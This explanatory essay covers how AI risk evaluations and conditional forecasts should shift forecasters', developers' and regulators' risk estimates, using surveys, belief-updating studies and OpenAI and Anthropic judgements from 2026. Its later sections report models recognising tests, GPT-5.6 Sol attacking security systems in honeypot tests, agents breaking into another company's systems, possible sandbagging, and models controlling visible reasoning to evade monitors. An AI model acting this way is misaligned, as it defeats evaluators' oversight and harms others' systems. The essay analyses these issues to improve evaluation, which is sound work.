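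To find evidence that might bring the groups together, the researchers needed a second measure. *Value of discrimination* is how much two people's disagreement should shrink, on average, once they learn whether an event happened. For each pair, the researchers add the divergence from the first person's estimate to the second's and the divergence in the other direction. If the estimates are a and b, the sum simplifies to

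disagreement = (a − b) × log₂(odds of a / odds of b)

The value of discrimination is the pair's disagreement now minus their expected disagreement after the event. A negative value means the event is expected to increase their disagreement.

Of the questions due to be settled by 2030, the one that did best was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of that year that leading AI models could do three things: plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, this event would reduce disagreement most. That figure combines two versions of the question. The table shows the pair in the middle of the ranking, under the pseudonyms used in the study.

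| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points | 1.64 bits |
| If an evaluator finds all three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points | 2.31 bits |
| If not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points | 1.33 bits |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance of such a finding, and Yael 31.5%. The researchers combined these by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22%. The expected disagreement is then 0.22 × 2.31 + 0.78 × 1.33, or about 1.55 bits, roughly 5% less than now.

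Rosenberg and colleagues also give the expected gap as 21.48 percentage points, apparently by reducing 22.7 by the same 5%. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, 1 point below 22.7.

Even that reduction depends on whose probabilities we use. Using her own, Yael can't expect her estimate to fall on average, and Blake's hardly changes whatever the result, so with her 31.5% the expected gap is still 22.7 points. With Blake's 15% it is 20.9, so in effect he expects Yael to move almost 2 points towards him. The published figure lies between the two.

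The expected convergence between the groups comes from the concerned participants, who would become slightly less worried if evaluators found nothing alarming. A positive finding would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, because both would become more worried but Yael's estimate would rise much more. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

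Some concerned participants said a positive finding would make them less worried, since it would mean evaluators had caught the problem by 2030. One sceptic said models might only barely meet the criteria. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who expect AI to be dangerous may picture an alarming version of an event, while those who don't may picture one that only technically fits the wording. If so, two respondents can give different conditional estimates without disagreeing about how to interpret any particular result.

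The answers may also depend on how long people think. The researchers asked about this finding twice, in slightly different words, requesting one answer in about ten minutes and the other in about an hour. The sceptics' median estimate after a positive finding was 0.25% in the quick version and 1% in the slow one. The group had only 11 people, so one or two changed answers could account for much of the difference, but a fourfold gap is large compared with most of the effects the researchers were trying to measure.

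Nearly every question has a further ambiguity. A respondent who is asked to estimate the risk if governments pass strict AI laws might consider only what the laws would do, or might also consider what must have happened to make governments pass them. Most participants seem to have considered both. That is the right reading for a study of evidence, but it means that a higher risk estimate after a new law does not show that respondents think the law would do harm.

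The event that would most widen disagreement was a change of mind by well-known AI safety researchers. If at least three of five named researchers halved their own risk estimates, the median estimate among concerned participants would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median among sceptics would not change.

### Choosing what to test

Six of the 37 questions in the study had no value of information for the median person in either group. One was whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them. Another was whether researchers would publish at least four examples of AI models pursuing goals such as acquiring resources as a means to another goal. Both groups thought this behaviour mattered, but several participants thought the question set too low a bar because four published examples would be too easy to produce.

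McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way of finding better questions. In interviews, they asked 21 experts and three superforecasters to each name an event that was at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The interviewers could then ask what else would change the estimate if that event happened, building a tree of conditions. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with definite criteria. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view.

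The team compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the ten. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Much of that gap reflects a difference in purpose, since people on forecasting platforms often choose questions simply because they find them interesting.

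The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It was worth 6.3% of the maximum on average, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. Careful interviewing therefore helped a great deal, but learning the answer to even the best question would leave most of the uncertainty. The method took more than 20 interviews, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that future users write only one or two questions per interview.

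When everyone expects a result, it will have little value even if the test is good. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters for the probability that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. They then asked how that probability would change if AI systems did well on various tests of AI research.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
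|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

Both groups thought they would learn little from a score above human level on the shorter tasks of RE-Bench, which take a human about a day, because many already expected one by 2027. A superforecaster who is 90% sure of such a score and puts the risk at 8% can't coherently raise her estimate above 8.9% when the score arrives, since 8/0.9 is about 8.9. A failure by 2027 would be much more informative to her, but the survey's conditions were about success.

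If AI succeeded at the month-long projects, the gap between the groups' medians would shrink from 12 points to 2.5. METR concludes that this result would resolve most of the groups' disagreement about faster progress. Unlike the value of discrimination, this reduction isn't an expected value, because it doesn't account for the chance that AI fails. The groups would still disagree about the consequences of faster progress. Experts' median estimates for four extreme social outcomes, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Assuming much faster progress didn't close this gap.

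### A condition that models had already met

In its 2025 biorisk survey, the institute asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

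The typical respondent to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AI to reach that standard only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already had. Models had probably also met another of the survey's conditions, which involved long written answers about biological threats, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

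A fivefold increase to 1.5% is coherent only for someone who gave the result no more than a 20% chance, which is plausible for people who didn't expect it until the 2030s. But the experts' estimate needn't be 1.5% now, because experts who learn of o3's score also learn other things. They can look at the questions, try the model, and decide that the test is easier or less relevant than they had assumed. Someone who pictured a system from 2032 when she answered 1.5% might reasonably choose a lower figure for a model from 2025. The announcement includes no second estimate from the same experts, so we don't know whether their estimates changed.

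Respondents also estimated how safeguards would change the risk. The experts' median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and similar materials to screen customers and orders. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, presents this as the more encouraging finding. The lower estimate depends on respondents' judgments of two hypothetical policies in a hypothetical world, and their errors about each could add up.

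The later survey about Active Site's laboratory trial might seem to show what happened next. Its respondents answered after o3's test, yet their median was also 0.3%:

| | 2025 biorisk survey | Active Site survey, first round |
|---|---|---|
| People behind the median | 46 experts | 65 experts and superforecasters |
| Event in 2028 | Human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 | Human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 or does at least $1 trillion of damage |
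| Median estimate | 0.3% | 0.3% |

If experts had revised as they said they would, the figure in the second column might be nearer 1.5%. The broader definition makes the low figure slightly more surprising, since an outbreak can qualify through damage alone. But the second group is mostly or entirely different people, many of them superforecasters, and some may not have heard of o3's score or thought it important. They could also have started from a lower estimate. The two medians therefore can't show that the experts failed to revise, but they are a reason to look for better evidence about whether people keep to their conditional estimates.

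Parry and colleagues also asked the Active Site respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models and the same number of participants. If 5% of novices with only the internet completed the core tasks and 25% of those with models did, the median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of those with models completed them, it rose to 1.3%.

The median was 0.3% if only 5% succeeded with models. A single person with these answers and a current estimate of 0.3% would be incoherent, because some results would raise her estimate and none would lower it. Suppose she gives the three results chances of 90%, 8% and 2%. Her current estimate should then be

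0.90 × 0.3% + 0.08 × 0.7% + 0.02 × 1.3% ≈ 0.35%

The difference is small, and group medians may not satisfy the rule even if every respondent's answers do. But researchers could run this check on each person's answers while the survey is still open, and let people correct them.

### From a benchmark score to the chance of an attack

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, asked experts for a series of conditional estimates. The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that can be ranked in difficulty by *first solve time*, which is how long the fastest human team took. They picked five puzzles with first solve times from 7 to 330 minutes.

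In the scenario, a criminal group has already tricked its way into a large American company's systems and now needs working malware. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with an AI model, assuming that puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. They had 7.5 minutes to read and answer alone, 5 minutes to discuss, and 2.5 minutes to revise.

The researchers told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from forecasters in another study. The experts' estimates were 30–35% for models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

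Eleven experts accepted the invitation and seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The estimates for the harder puzzles therefore come from five people, three in one discussion group and two in the other. The first group thought that an AI able to solve hard puzzles would help the many criminals with limited skills. The second gave much lower estimates because it thought real attacks are messier than puzzles. Members of each group had moved towards a shared view during discussion, so the top range is closer to two independent opinions than to five.

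Several features of the workshop could also have raised the estimates. The puzzles came in order of difficulty, and some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Nobody's final estimate for the easiest puzzle was below the 25% they had been told, although one expert said that attackers probably had those skills already. Participants made different assumptions about whether the model could solve a puzzle once or every time. Randomizing the order of the puzzles and asking a more precise question would address much of this.

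The 25% is the attacker's chance of success without AI, not a pre-test estimate, so the rise from 25% to 35% is the experts' estimate of how much AI helps. An expert would make a pre-test estimate for an attacker who has a particular model, before learning how that model did on Cybench. If she already guessed that the model could solve puzzles of middling difficulty, she might say 34%, and learning the score would raise her estimate by only one percentage point. To calculate the benchmark's value of information, the researchers would have needed each expert's probabilities for the possible scores and her risk estimate given each score.

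Malware is only one step in an attack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extend the approach to whole scenarios in six stages:

1. Choose the scenarios, by type of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each one into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
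3. Estimate all of these for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose the benchmarks or other evidence that will indicate how much AI helps.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change given different results.
6. Combine the answers.

Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A computer then draws a random value from each range, multiplies these values to get a year's damage, and repeats this many times (a Monte Carlo simulation). The aim is to produce statements such as "a model that scores above X makes it 90% likely that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion", which a company or regulator could compare with a limit set in advance. Because suitable experts are scarce, the team has also explored using language models to make the estimates, after checking their answers against people's.

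Multiplying conditional estimates can turn a modest increase at each step into a large relative increase in the total. If an attack has three steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 25% to 35%, the chance of completing all three rises from 1.6% to 4.3%, almost three times as high. Errors grow in the same way. If the true chance with AI is 30% at each step, the total should be 2.7% rather than 4.3%. Random errors at different steps will partly cancel out, but an upward bias like the one participants noticed in the pilot would raise the estimate at every step.

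### Whether people revise as they said they would

All these studies assume that a respondent's conditional estimate is a good guide to what she would believe after seeing the result. Bayes' rule requires the two to be equal if the result is the only relevant thing she learns. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) directly tested whether people behave this way.

In two of their experiments, students at Princeton University saw a deck of 20 cards, each with a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other. The cards went by too fast to count. Each student then drew a card face down. Some students saw half of it, such as a green square, and estimated the chance that the other half was a duck. Others saw neither half and estimated the chance of a duck *supposing* that the square was green. The two groups' average answers were nearly the same, but the students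 who only supposed made larger errors. Their estimates were off by 16 points in the first experiment and 21 in the second, compared with 9 and 13 for the students who saw half the card.

The third experiment was closer to a forecasting survey. Students estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won or lost a particular state in the 1992 presidential election. One group first saw his real result in another state, a second group was asked to suppose that result, and a control group considered the state by itself.

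| | Average estimate | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the other state's result | 64% | 0.18 |
| Supposed it | 53% | 0.25 |
| Control | 51% | 0.29 |

People who learned a result gave estimates that averaged 13 points higher than the control group's, while people who only supposed the same result averaged 2 points higher. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to imagine really believing something. For example, they ask whether anyone could predict how they would revise their other beliefs if they heard that lions were roaming the neighbourhood.

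Some of the learners' greater movement and accuracy could instead come from extra evidence. Each student went through five rounds, so by the end the learners had seen Clinton's real results in five states and the others had seen none. The experiment also compared different people, so it can't show how far any one student would have departed from her own conditional estimate.

Economists have since found a similar pattern. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) uses the same benchmark, that someone's beliefs should be the same whether she has received a piece of news or is only considering the case in which she receives it. The December 2024 version reports that people depart significantly from Bayes' rule when they reason about hypothetical news, partly because they treat it as less informative than real news.

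If forecasters do the same, their conditional estimates will understate how much a result would change their minds. A concerned participant who predicted moving to 6% might actually move to 3%. But in the medical survey, practitioners who only imagined a positive stress test went from 10% to 70%, far more than the evidence justified. People may react too little to hypothetical evidence about elections and too much to hypothetical evidence about diseases they recognise. These studies are not enough to choose a reliable correction for AI forecasts.

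A direct test would compare each forecaster's conditional estimate with the same person's estimate after the result is known. McCaslin and colleagues list this as future work, for when their questions begin to resolve in 2030. The Active Site survey could provide an earlier answer. It was designed partly to record in advance how forecasters' estimates would change with different trial results, and most of the forecasters answered again after learning the actual result. Parry and colleagues report how many people raised or lowered their estimates, but they don't compare those revisions with what each person had said beforehand.

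The comparison would be simple to make. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.3%, says she would go to 0.15% after a result like the real one, and in fact goes to 0.2%. On a logarithmic scale, she has made about 60% of the revision she predicted. Researchers could report the median of this figure, together with the number of people who moved in the opposite direction from the one they had predicted. (It is undefined for anyone who predicted no change, so they would have to count those people separately.)

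Even so, a mismatch wouldn't prove that she had misjudged her own reaction. The forecasters had seen each other's estimates, three months had passed, and a real trial comes with details that a one-line description leaves out. A close match could also mislead if people who had written down 0.15% repeated it to look consistent. To check for that, researchers could ask a random half of respondents for conditional estimates, show everyone the result, and see whether the two halves revise differently.

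## Asking AI developers and regulators for their estimates

Unlike the forecasters who revised their outbreak estimates after the laboratory trial, developers and regulators have a say in which AI systems companies release, so it matters more whether an evaluation changes their minds. They are also harder to study, because they see results in stages and may face consequences for giving an awkward answer.

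OpenAI and Anthropic publish judgements about how dangerous their models are, and each changed an important judgement in the summer of 2026. Their announcements include the companies' conclusions but leave out most of what a before-and-after study would record.

### OpenAI's announcements about Astra

OpenAI classifies its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit *zero-days* (flaws that a product's makers don't yet know about) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

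OpenAI first discussed whether its Astra model had reached this level in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and returned to the question in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It announced its conclusion in *Path to Astra* (2026) and repeated it on the day of release in *Safety overview* (2026).

| Date | OpenAI's position | Evidence it cited |
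|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" Critical | Internal evaluations from the past few days, and expert assessments |
| 18 August | Astra "may meet" the threshold | "Preliminary evidence" |
| 1 September | It believes Astra meets the threshold | More benchmarks, and expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system |
| 3 September | Astra is its first model at Critical | The same conclusion, restated at release |

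OpenAI became more confident, but nobody can calculate by how much, because "cannot rule out" could mean that Critical was 5% likely or 60% likely. If "believes" means 95%, the evidence from August multiplied the odds by 361 in the first case and by about 13 in the second.

The August statement isn't a pre-test estimate for the first evaluations either, since OpenAI had already seen their results. OpenAI reached its view the night before the announcement. To learn what those evaluations contributed, researchers would have needed an estimate from before the evaluations began. OpenAI had placed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, the level below Critical, but we can't infer from that what its staff expected of Astra.

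OpenAI's actions reveal a little about its beliefs. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. The pause suggests only that OpenAI's estimate was above its threshold for such a precaution, which the announcement doesn't give. A company with a threshold of 5% would pause the work whether its estimate was 20% or 60%.

Some of the pauses had a second cause. OpenAI stopped certain training runs for two weeks after agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra took no part in that attack, but the pause covered some of its training. A researcher who attributed every pause to Astra's test results would therefore overestimate the effect of those results.

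The word "many" in the definition is also open to interpretation. By 1 September, Astra had built one chain of exploits that escaped a browser's protections and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system. Someone could accept both findings and still doubt that they cover "many" systems. OpenAI's change of position may therefore reflect both new beliefs about the model and a decision about how to read its own policy. Researchers running a before-and-after study would settle the definition first, perhaps by listing ten products and asking whether the model could exploit at least five.

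### Anthropic's misalignment ratings

Anthropic uses words to rate the risk from misalignment, which here means that a model with access to important systems acts in ways its developers never intended and makes a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible" when Claude Opus 4.6 was its most capable model. The next three entries show how loosely the words follow the judgements behind them:

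| 2026 | The word | The judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|
| April, Claude Mythos Preview | Still "very low" | The risk is higher than for earlier models |
| June, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Low" becomes "very low" | No change |
| August, risk report | "Very low" becomes "low" | More uncertainty, though the arguments probably still supported a lower rating |

In April, Anthropic thought the risk had risen, but not enough to describe it with a different word. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, because it didn't match the detailed section. Anyone who tracked only the summaries would have recorded this correction as a fall in concern.

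The August change is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, still rated the risk "very low". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, explains that Anthropic had since raised the rating to "low" because disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, though it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

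Anthropic's staff may have come to think a catastrophe was more probable. Or their best estimate may have hardly changed while the range they considered plausible widened, and they chose the word to fit the top of that range. Both could be partly true, since widening a range mostly upwards also raises its average. Asking each person for a best estimate and a range, before and after the disclosures, would have distinguished these explanations.

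The event being rated also changed. The July rating covers "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions substantially enable, while the September rating covers "catastrophic harm" from misalignment. Catastrophic harm is presumably rarer, so a person whose beliefs stayed the same should have given a lower rating in September, not a higher one.

Even consistent labels could hide a large change in belief and show a small one, as doctors' verbal categories do. If "very low" meant under 1%, an estimate could rise from 0.1% to 0.9% without changing the label, but a rise from 0.9% to 1.1% would change it.

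A developer can also assign a model to a safety category as a precaution. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, but says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has reached this level. The safeguards would be the same whether its staff thought the probability was 90% or 30%.

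### How developers weigh individual tests

Companies sometimes explain how informative a test is. Anthropic used to run a set of automated research tasks as a "rule-out" test, meaning that a model that failed them probably lacked the skills to speed up AI research dramatically. Opus 5 passed the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic reported its scores but no longer relied on them. It didn't run the tasks for Mythos 5.1. This is reasonable, because a pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1 if a model would pass whether or not it could replace researchers.

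In CoBench, another internal test, a model gets an old snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and treats Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that it can't.

That gives one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. It implies that a score under 85% is improbable if the model can replace the staff, but we also need the probability of such a score if the model can't. If the two probabilities are 5% and 95%, the ratio is about 0.05, which would lower someone's estimate that the model can replace the staff from 10% to 0.6%. Anthropic would need to publish only one more number for readers to do this calculation themselves.

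In a third test, a model must run an online influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated (so easy that the best models score about the same) and its targets are simulated people. These are good reasons for caution, but a developer that gives such reasons only after an unwelcome result will look as if it is making excuses. It could remove that suspicion by writing down beforehand which scores it would consider inconclusive.

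Anthropic also says it may skip expensive investigations, such as uplift trials, for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. This amounts to a forecast that the trials would have little diagnostic-thinking efficacy. The company could check the forecast by running a few randomly chosen trials that it would otherwise skip, and asking its staff for estimates before and after they see the results.

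### How officials respond to research

The best-known experiments on officials' beliefs concern social and economic policy rather than AI. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), the economists Vivalt and Coville asked policymakers, development workers and researchers to estimate the effects of development programmes, then showed them evidence from evaluations and asked again. Relative to Bayes' rule, participants gave more weight to good news than to bad. They also took too little account of how precise the evidence was.

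*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, and revised their beliefs after learning them. They valued studies with larger samples more. In another, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters.

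The second Brazilian experiment measured what municipalities did, which is level 4 of Fryback and Thornbury's hierarchy. A similar trial with AI regulators would be difficult, because there are few of them and a reminder letter is much easier to adopt than a restriction on a new model. The experiments on beliefs would be easier to adapt to AI. A reassuring evaluation is good news for a developer that wants to release a model, so researchers should check whether its staff respond more strongly to reassuring results than to alarming ones.

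### A design for developers and regulators

AI developers and regulators can follow the same procedure as doctors, but they should also say in advance how likely each result is, and someone should record the decision that follows.

1. The researchers write a claim that outsiders could later check, such as "a skilled team with three months could use this model to exploit at least five of these ten products".
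2. Each respondent lists the results they have already seen and gives the probability that the claim is true. An outside organisation seals the answers.
3. For each possible range of scores, the respondent says how likely it is if the claim is true and how likely if it is false.
4. The evaluators disclose the result to everyone at the same time and in the same form.
5. Respondents give a new estimate alone, then another after discussing the result.
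6. Those in charge record what they decided, their reasons, and the probability at which they would have decided differently.

If there are enough respondents, a random half can repeat their estimates before they see the result, as a comparison group.

An external evaluation is a natural opportunity to collect estimates. When METR assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, it started with material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also had access to the model for 10 business days to run a few tests of its own. METR's staff could have read the material and sealed an estimate before running the tests.

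Their results were mixed. Mythos 5.1 did much better than two other recent Anthropic models in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but was below expert level on the two tests that required the most judgement. Anthropic quotes METR's conclusion that the model is probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. We can't tell whether METR would have concluded the same after reading the material alone. METR also used a source that it couldn't disclose, so outsiders can't reconstruct its starting point. A sealed estimate would have recorded that starting point without revealing the source.

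### A worked case

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. Before an evaluation, she says that a positive result is 80% likely if the capability exists and 20% likely if it doesn't.

| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if the capability exists | 80% | 20% |
| Chance if it does not | 20% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 0.25 |
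| Overall chance of this result | 32% | 68% |
| Estimate she should reach | 50% | 6% |

The result is positive, and she moves only to 25%. Her implied likelihood ratio is

(0.25/0.75) / (0.20/0.80) = 1.33

which is far below the 4 that she gave in advance. On a logarithmic scale, she has made about a fifth of the revision that her own figures call for.

She may have anchored on 20%, or she may have learned something about the test, for example that the evaluators gave the model hints. Researchers can ask her to state the likelihoods again. If she now thinks a model without the capability would produce a positive result 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.80/0.60 = 1.33 and 25% is correct, which means she has learned more about the test than about the model. If she still says 80% and 20%, her answer of 25% is inconsistent with her own likelihoods, and the researchers can show her the calculation.

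A colleague who also ends at 25% might have started at 7.7% and used the full ratio of 4. The two regulators disagree about how much to trust the evaluation, so they would probably react differently to the next one. Researchers would have missed this disagreement if they had asked only for final estimates.

The decision record shows whether the difference matters. If the regulator's policy is to require extra safeguards above 40%, her own likelihoods imply an estimate above that threshold, but the estimate she gave was below it. If the threshold is 10%, the shortfall does not affect the decision.

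The bias that Vivalt and Coville found would show up across many evaluations. Imagine a developer who starts at 20% and agrees with the regulator's likelihoods, but treats a positive result as if its ratio were 2 and a negative one as if it were 1/8. He ends at 33% after a positive result and 3% after a negative one. If his starting estimates are right, his average final estimate will be

0.32 × 33% + 0.68 × 3% ≈ 13%

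so he becomes steadily more reassured than the evidence justifies. Researchers should therefore compare stated and implied ratios separately for alarming and reassuring results.

Real evaluations usually produce a score rather than a simple positive or negative. Respondents can give a likelihood for each range of scores:

| Score | If the capability exists | If it does not | Likelihood ratio | From 20% to |
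|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| Middle | 25% | 25% | 1 | 20% |
| Low | 15% | 65% | 0.23 | 5% |

The middle row is an inconclusive result, and the respondent has identified it before anybody knows whether the model will land there.

Respondents also need to consider how a test result could mislead them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the training data may have included the problems or their solutions, so it built a new set from 20 more recent flaws. Suppose a model with the capability has a 90% chance of a perfect score on either set, while a model without it has a 5% chance on the new set and, because of leaked problems, a 40% chance on the original. The likelihood ratio for a perfect score is then 18 on the new set but only 2.25 on the original.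 Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model had the capability should raise that to 82% after a perfect score on the new set, but only to 36% after one on the original.

### Getting honest answers

Companies can collect estimates from their employees. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Claude Mythos Preview than with no AI help, and the geometric mean of their answers was about 4 times. The company estimated that the model sped up its overall progress by a factor of less than 2. These are different quantities, because an engineer can write code faster while the company still waits for experiments to finish. METR suspects that the staff's answers were too high, even though the staff probably had no particular reason to mislead anyone.

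People can have reasons to misreport their risk estimates. An employee of an AI developer may understate a risk to avoid delaying a release, and a regulator may exaggerate one to avoid being blamed for missing it. If respondents know that estimates above 40% trigger a delay, an employee who believes the risk is 45% has a reason to write 39%.

An outside organisation can keep individual answers confidential and publish only a summary. Researchers can also collect the estimates separately from the votes on release, and use the Brier score to reward accurate estimates when the outcome is known. These measures don't fully protect respondents, because colleagues in a group of five may guess who gave the highest figure, and a court might order the organisation to hand over its records.

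A regulator who misstates her odds does less damage if she misstates them by the same factor each time. Suppose she really moves from 20% to 50% but always reports half her true odds. She will report 11% and 33%, and the ratio of her later odds to her earlier odds will still be 4. Both estimates are too low, but together they correctly show how much the result changed her belief. If she is honest at first and halves her odds only after an embarrassing result, she will report 20% and 33%, a ratio of 2. An honest person who underreacted to the result would report the same numbers. Asking her for likelihoods in advance will expose the gap between the two ratios, but no remedy can establish whether she misjudged the result or misreported her belief.

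### Staff who saw early results

Developers can rarely give an estimate before they have seen any evidence about a model. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training and considers the trend in its final judgement. Its staff also used Opus 5 extensively in their own work before release, and the company calls that experience the most significant factor in its conclusion that the model can't replace its researchers. The last evaluation may therefore teach the staff little.

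Asking for estimates at several stages would help. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 10% before training. She raises it to 18% after testing an early version, 35% after using the model herself, and 38% after the final evaluation. The final evaluation multiplies her odds by 1.14, while all the evidence together multiplies them by 5.5. A study that began a week before release would miss nearly all of this change.

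When researchers can't start before training, they can hold back one new test until everyone has given an estimate, or question people who haven't seen the early results, such as board members or another team. Those people will know less about the model, though, so they may react differently from the decision-makers.

Regulators may have seen less than developers, but they are likely to hear about results through a company's own summary or the press, so they should seal their estimates before the first briefing. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies to test Astra. An agency doing such testing could record what it expects before its testers get access, and again before it reads the company's results.

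### Decisions made by groups

Researchers have to ask the individuals who take part in a company's decision for their estimates and find out how the group combines their views, because the company has no single probability to record. When OpenAI writes "we now believe", for example, it doesn't say how many people "we" includes or how much they agree.

Suppose five members of a safety committee see the positive result from the worked case, and each uses the correct ratio of 4:

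| Member | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 17% |
| B | 10% | 31% |
| C | 20% | 50% |
| D | 30% | 63% |
| E | 50% | 80% |

If the committee adds safeguards when its median estimate is above 40%, the result changes its decision, because the median rises from 20% to 50%. If it adds them whenever any member's estimate is above 40%, the result doesn't change the decision, because E's estimate was already above 40% before the test. The members learned the same amount under both rules, so the researchers need to know the rule to explain the decision.

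Asking members for estimates before and after their meeting shows how much the discussion changed their views. If a member's estimate falls from 80% to 50%, she may have heard a good argument or deferred to a senior colleague. Researchers can ask her what the argument was, but she might be reluctant to admit that no argument persuaded her.

Five people are also too few for reliable statistics. The committee could ask the same questions about every new model and combine the answers over several years, but estimates from the same five people would still not be independent, and both the models and the tests would keep changing. The only good remedy may be to persuade several companies to use the same design.

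### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a blood sample, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic found elevated levels of this awareness in Opus 5, though lower than in some other recent models. Its main precaution was to run alignment tests with real company code and tools, based on real sessions in which a model would have had a good chance to undermine the company. Anthropic thinks the model's awareness is unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions.

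OpenAI set traps, which it calls honeypots, by giving models extremely difficult hacking tasks and watching whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's result is much less reassuring if it recognised the trap.

Suppose a trustworthy model has a 95% chance of passing such a test, while an untrustworthy one always passes if it recognises the test and has a 20% chance of passing if it doesn't. The table shows how much a pass should reassure someone who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is untrustworthy.

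| How often an untrustworthy model recognises the test | Its chance of passing | Estimate after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 5% |
| Half the time | 60% | 14% |
| Always | 100% | 21% |

Respondents should estimate separately how likely the model is to recognise the test. Otherwise, two people may draw different conclusions from a pass and never discover that they disagree about how likely the model was to recognise the test.

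No one can measure recognition reliably if the model hides it. Developers look for signs of it in the reasoning that models write before answering. But Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in that reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. More realistic tests reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

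Positive results on capability tests are harder to fake. A model might deliberately fail to write a working exploit, but it can't pretend to succeed if the evaluators run the exploit and check what happens. Recognition is therefore mainly a reason to distrust a negative result on a capability test.

### Substitutes for a reference standard

Doctors can sometimes find out what was wrong with a patient. AI evaluators usually have to settle for something less conclusive:

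| Substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Experts test the model with more time and better tools | Failure doesn't prove that the capability is absent |
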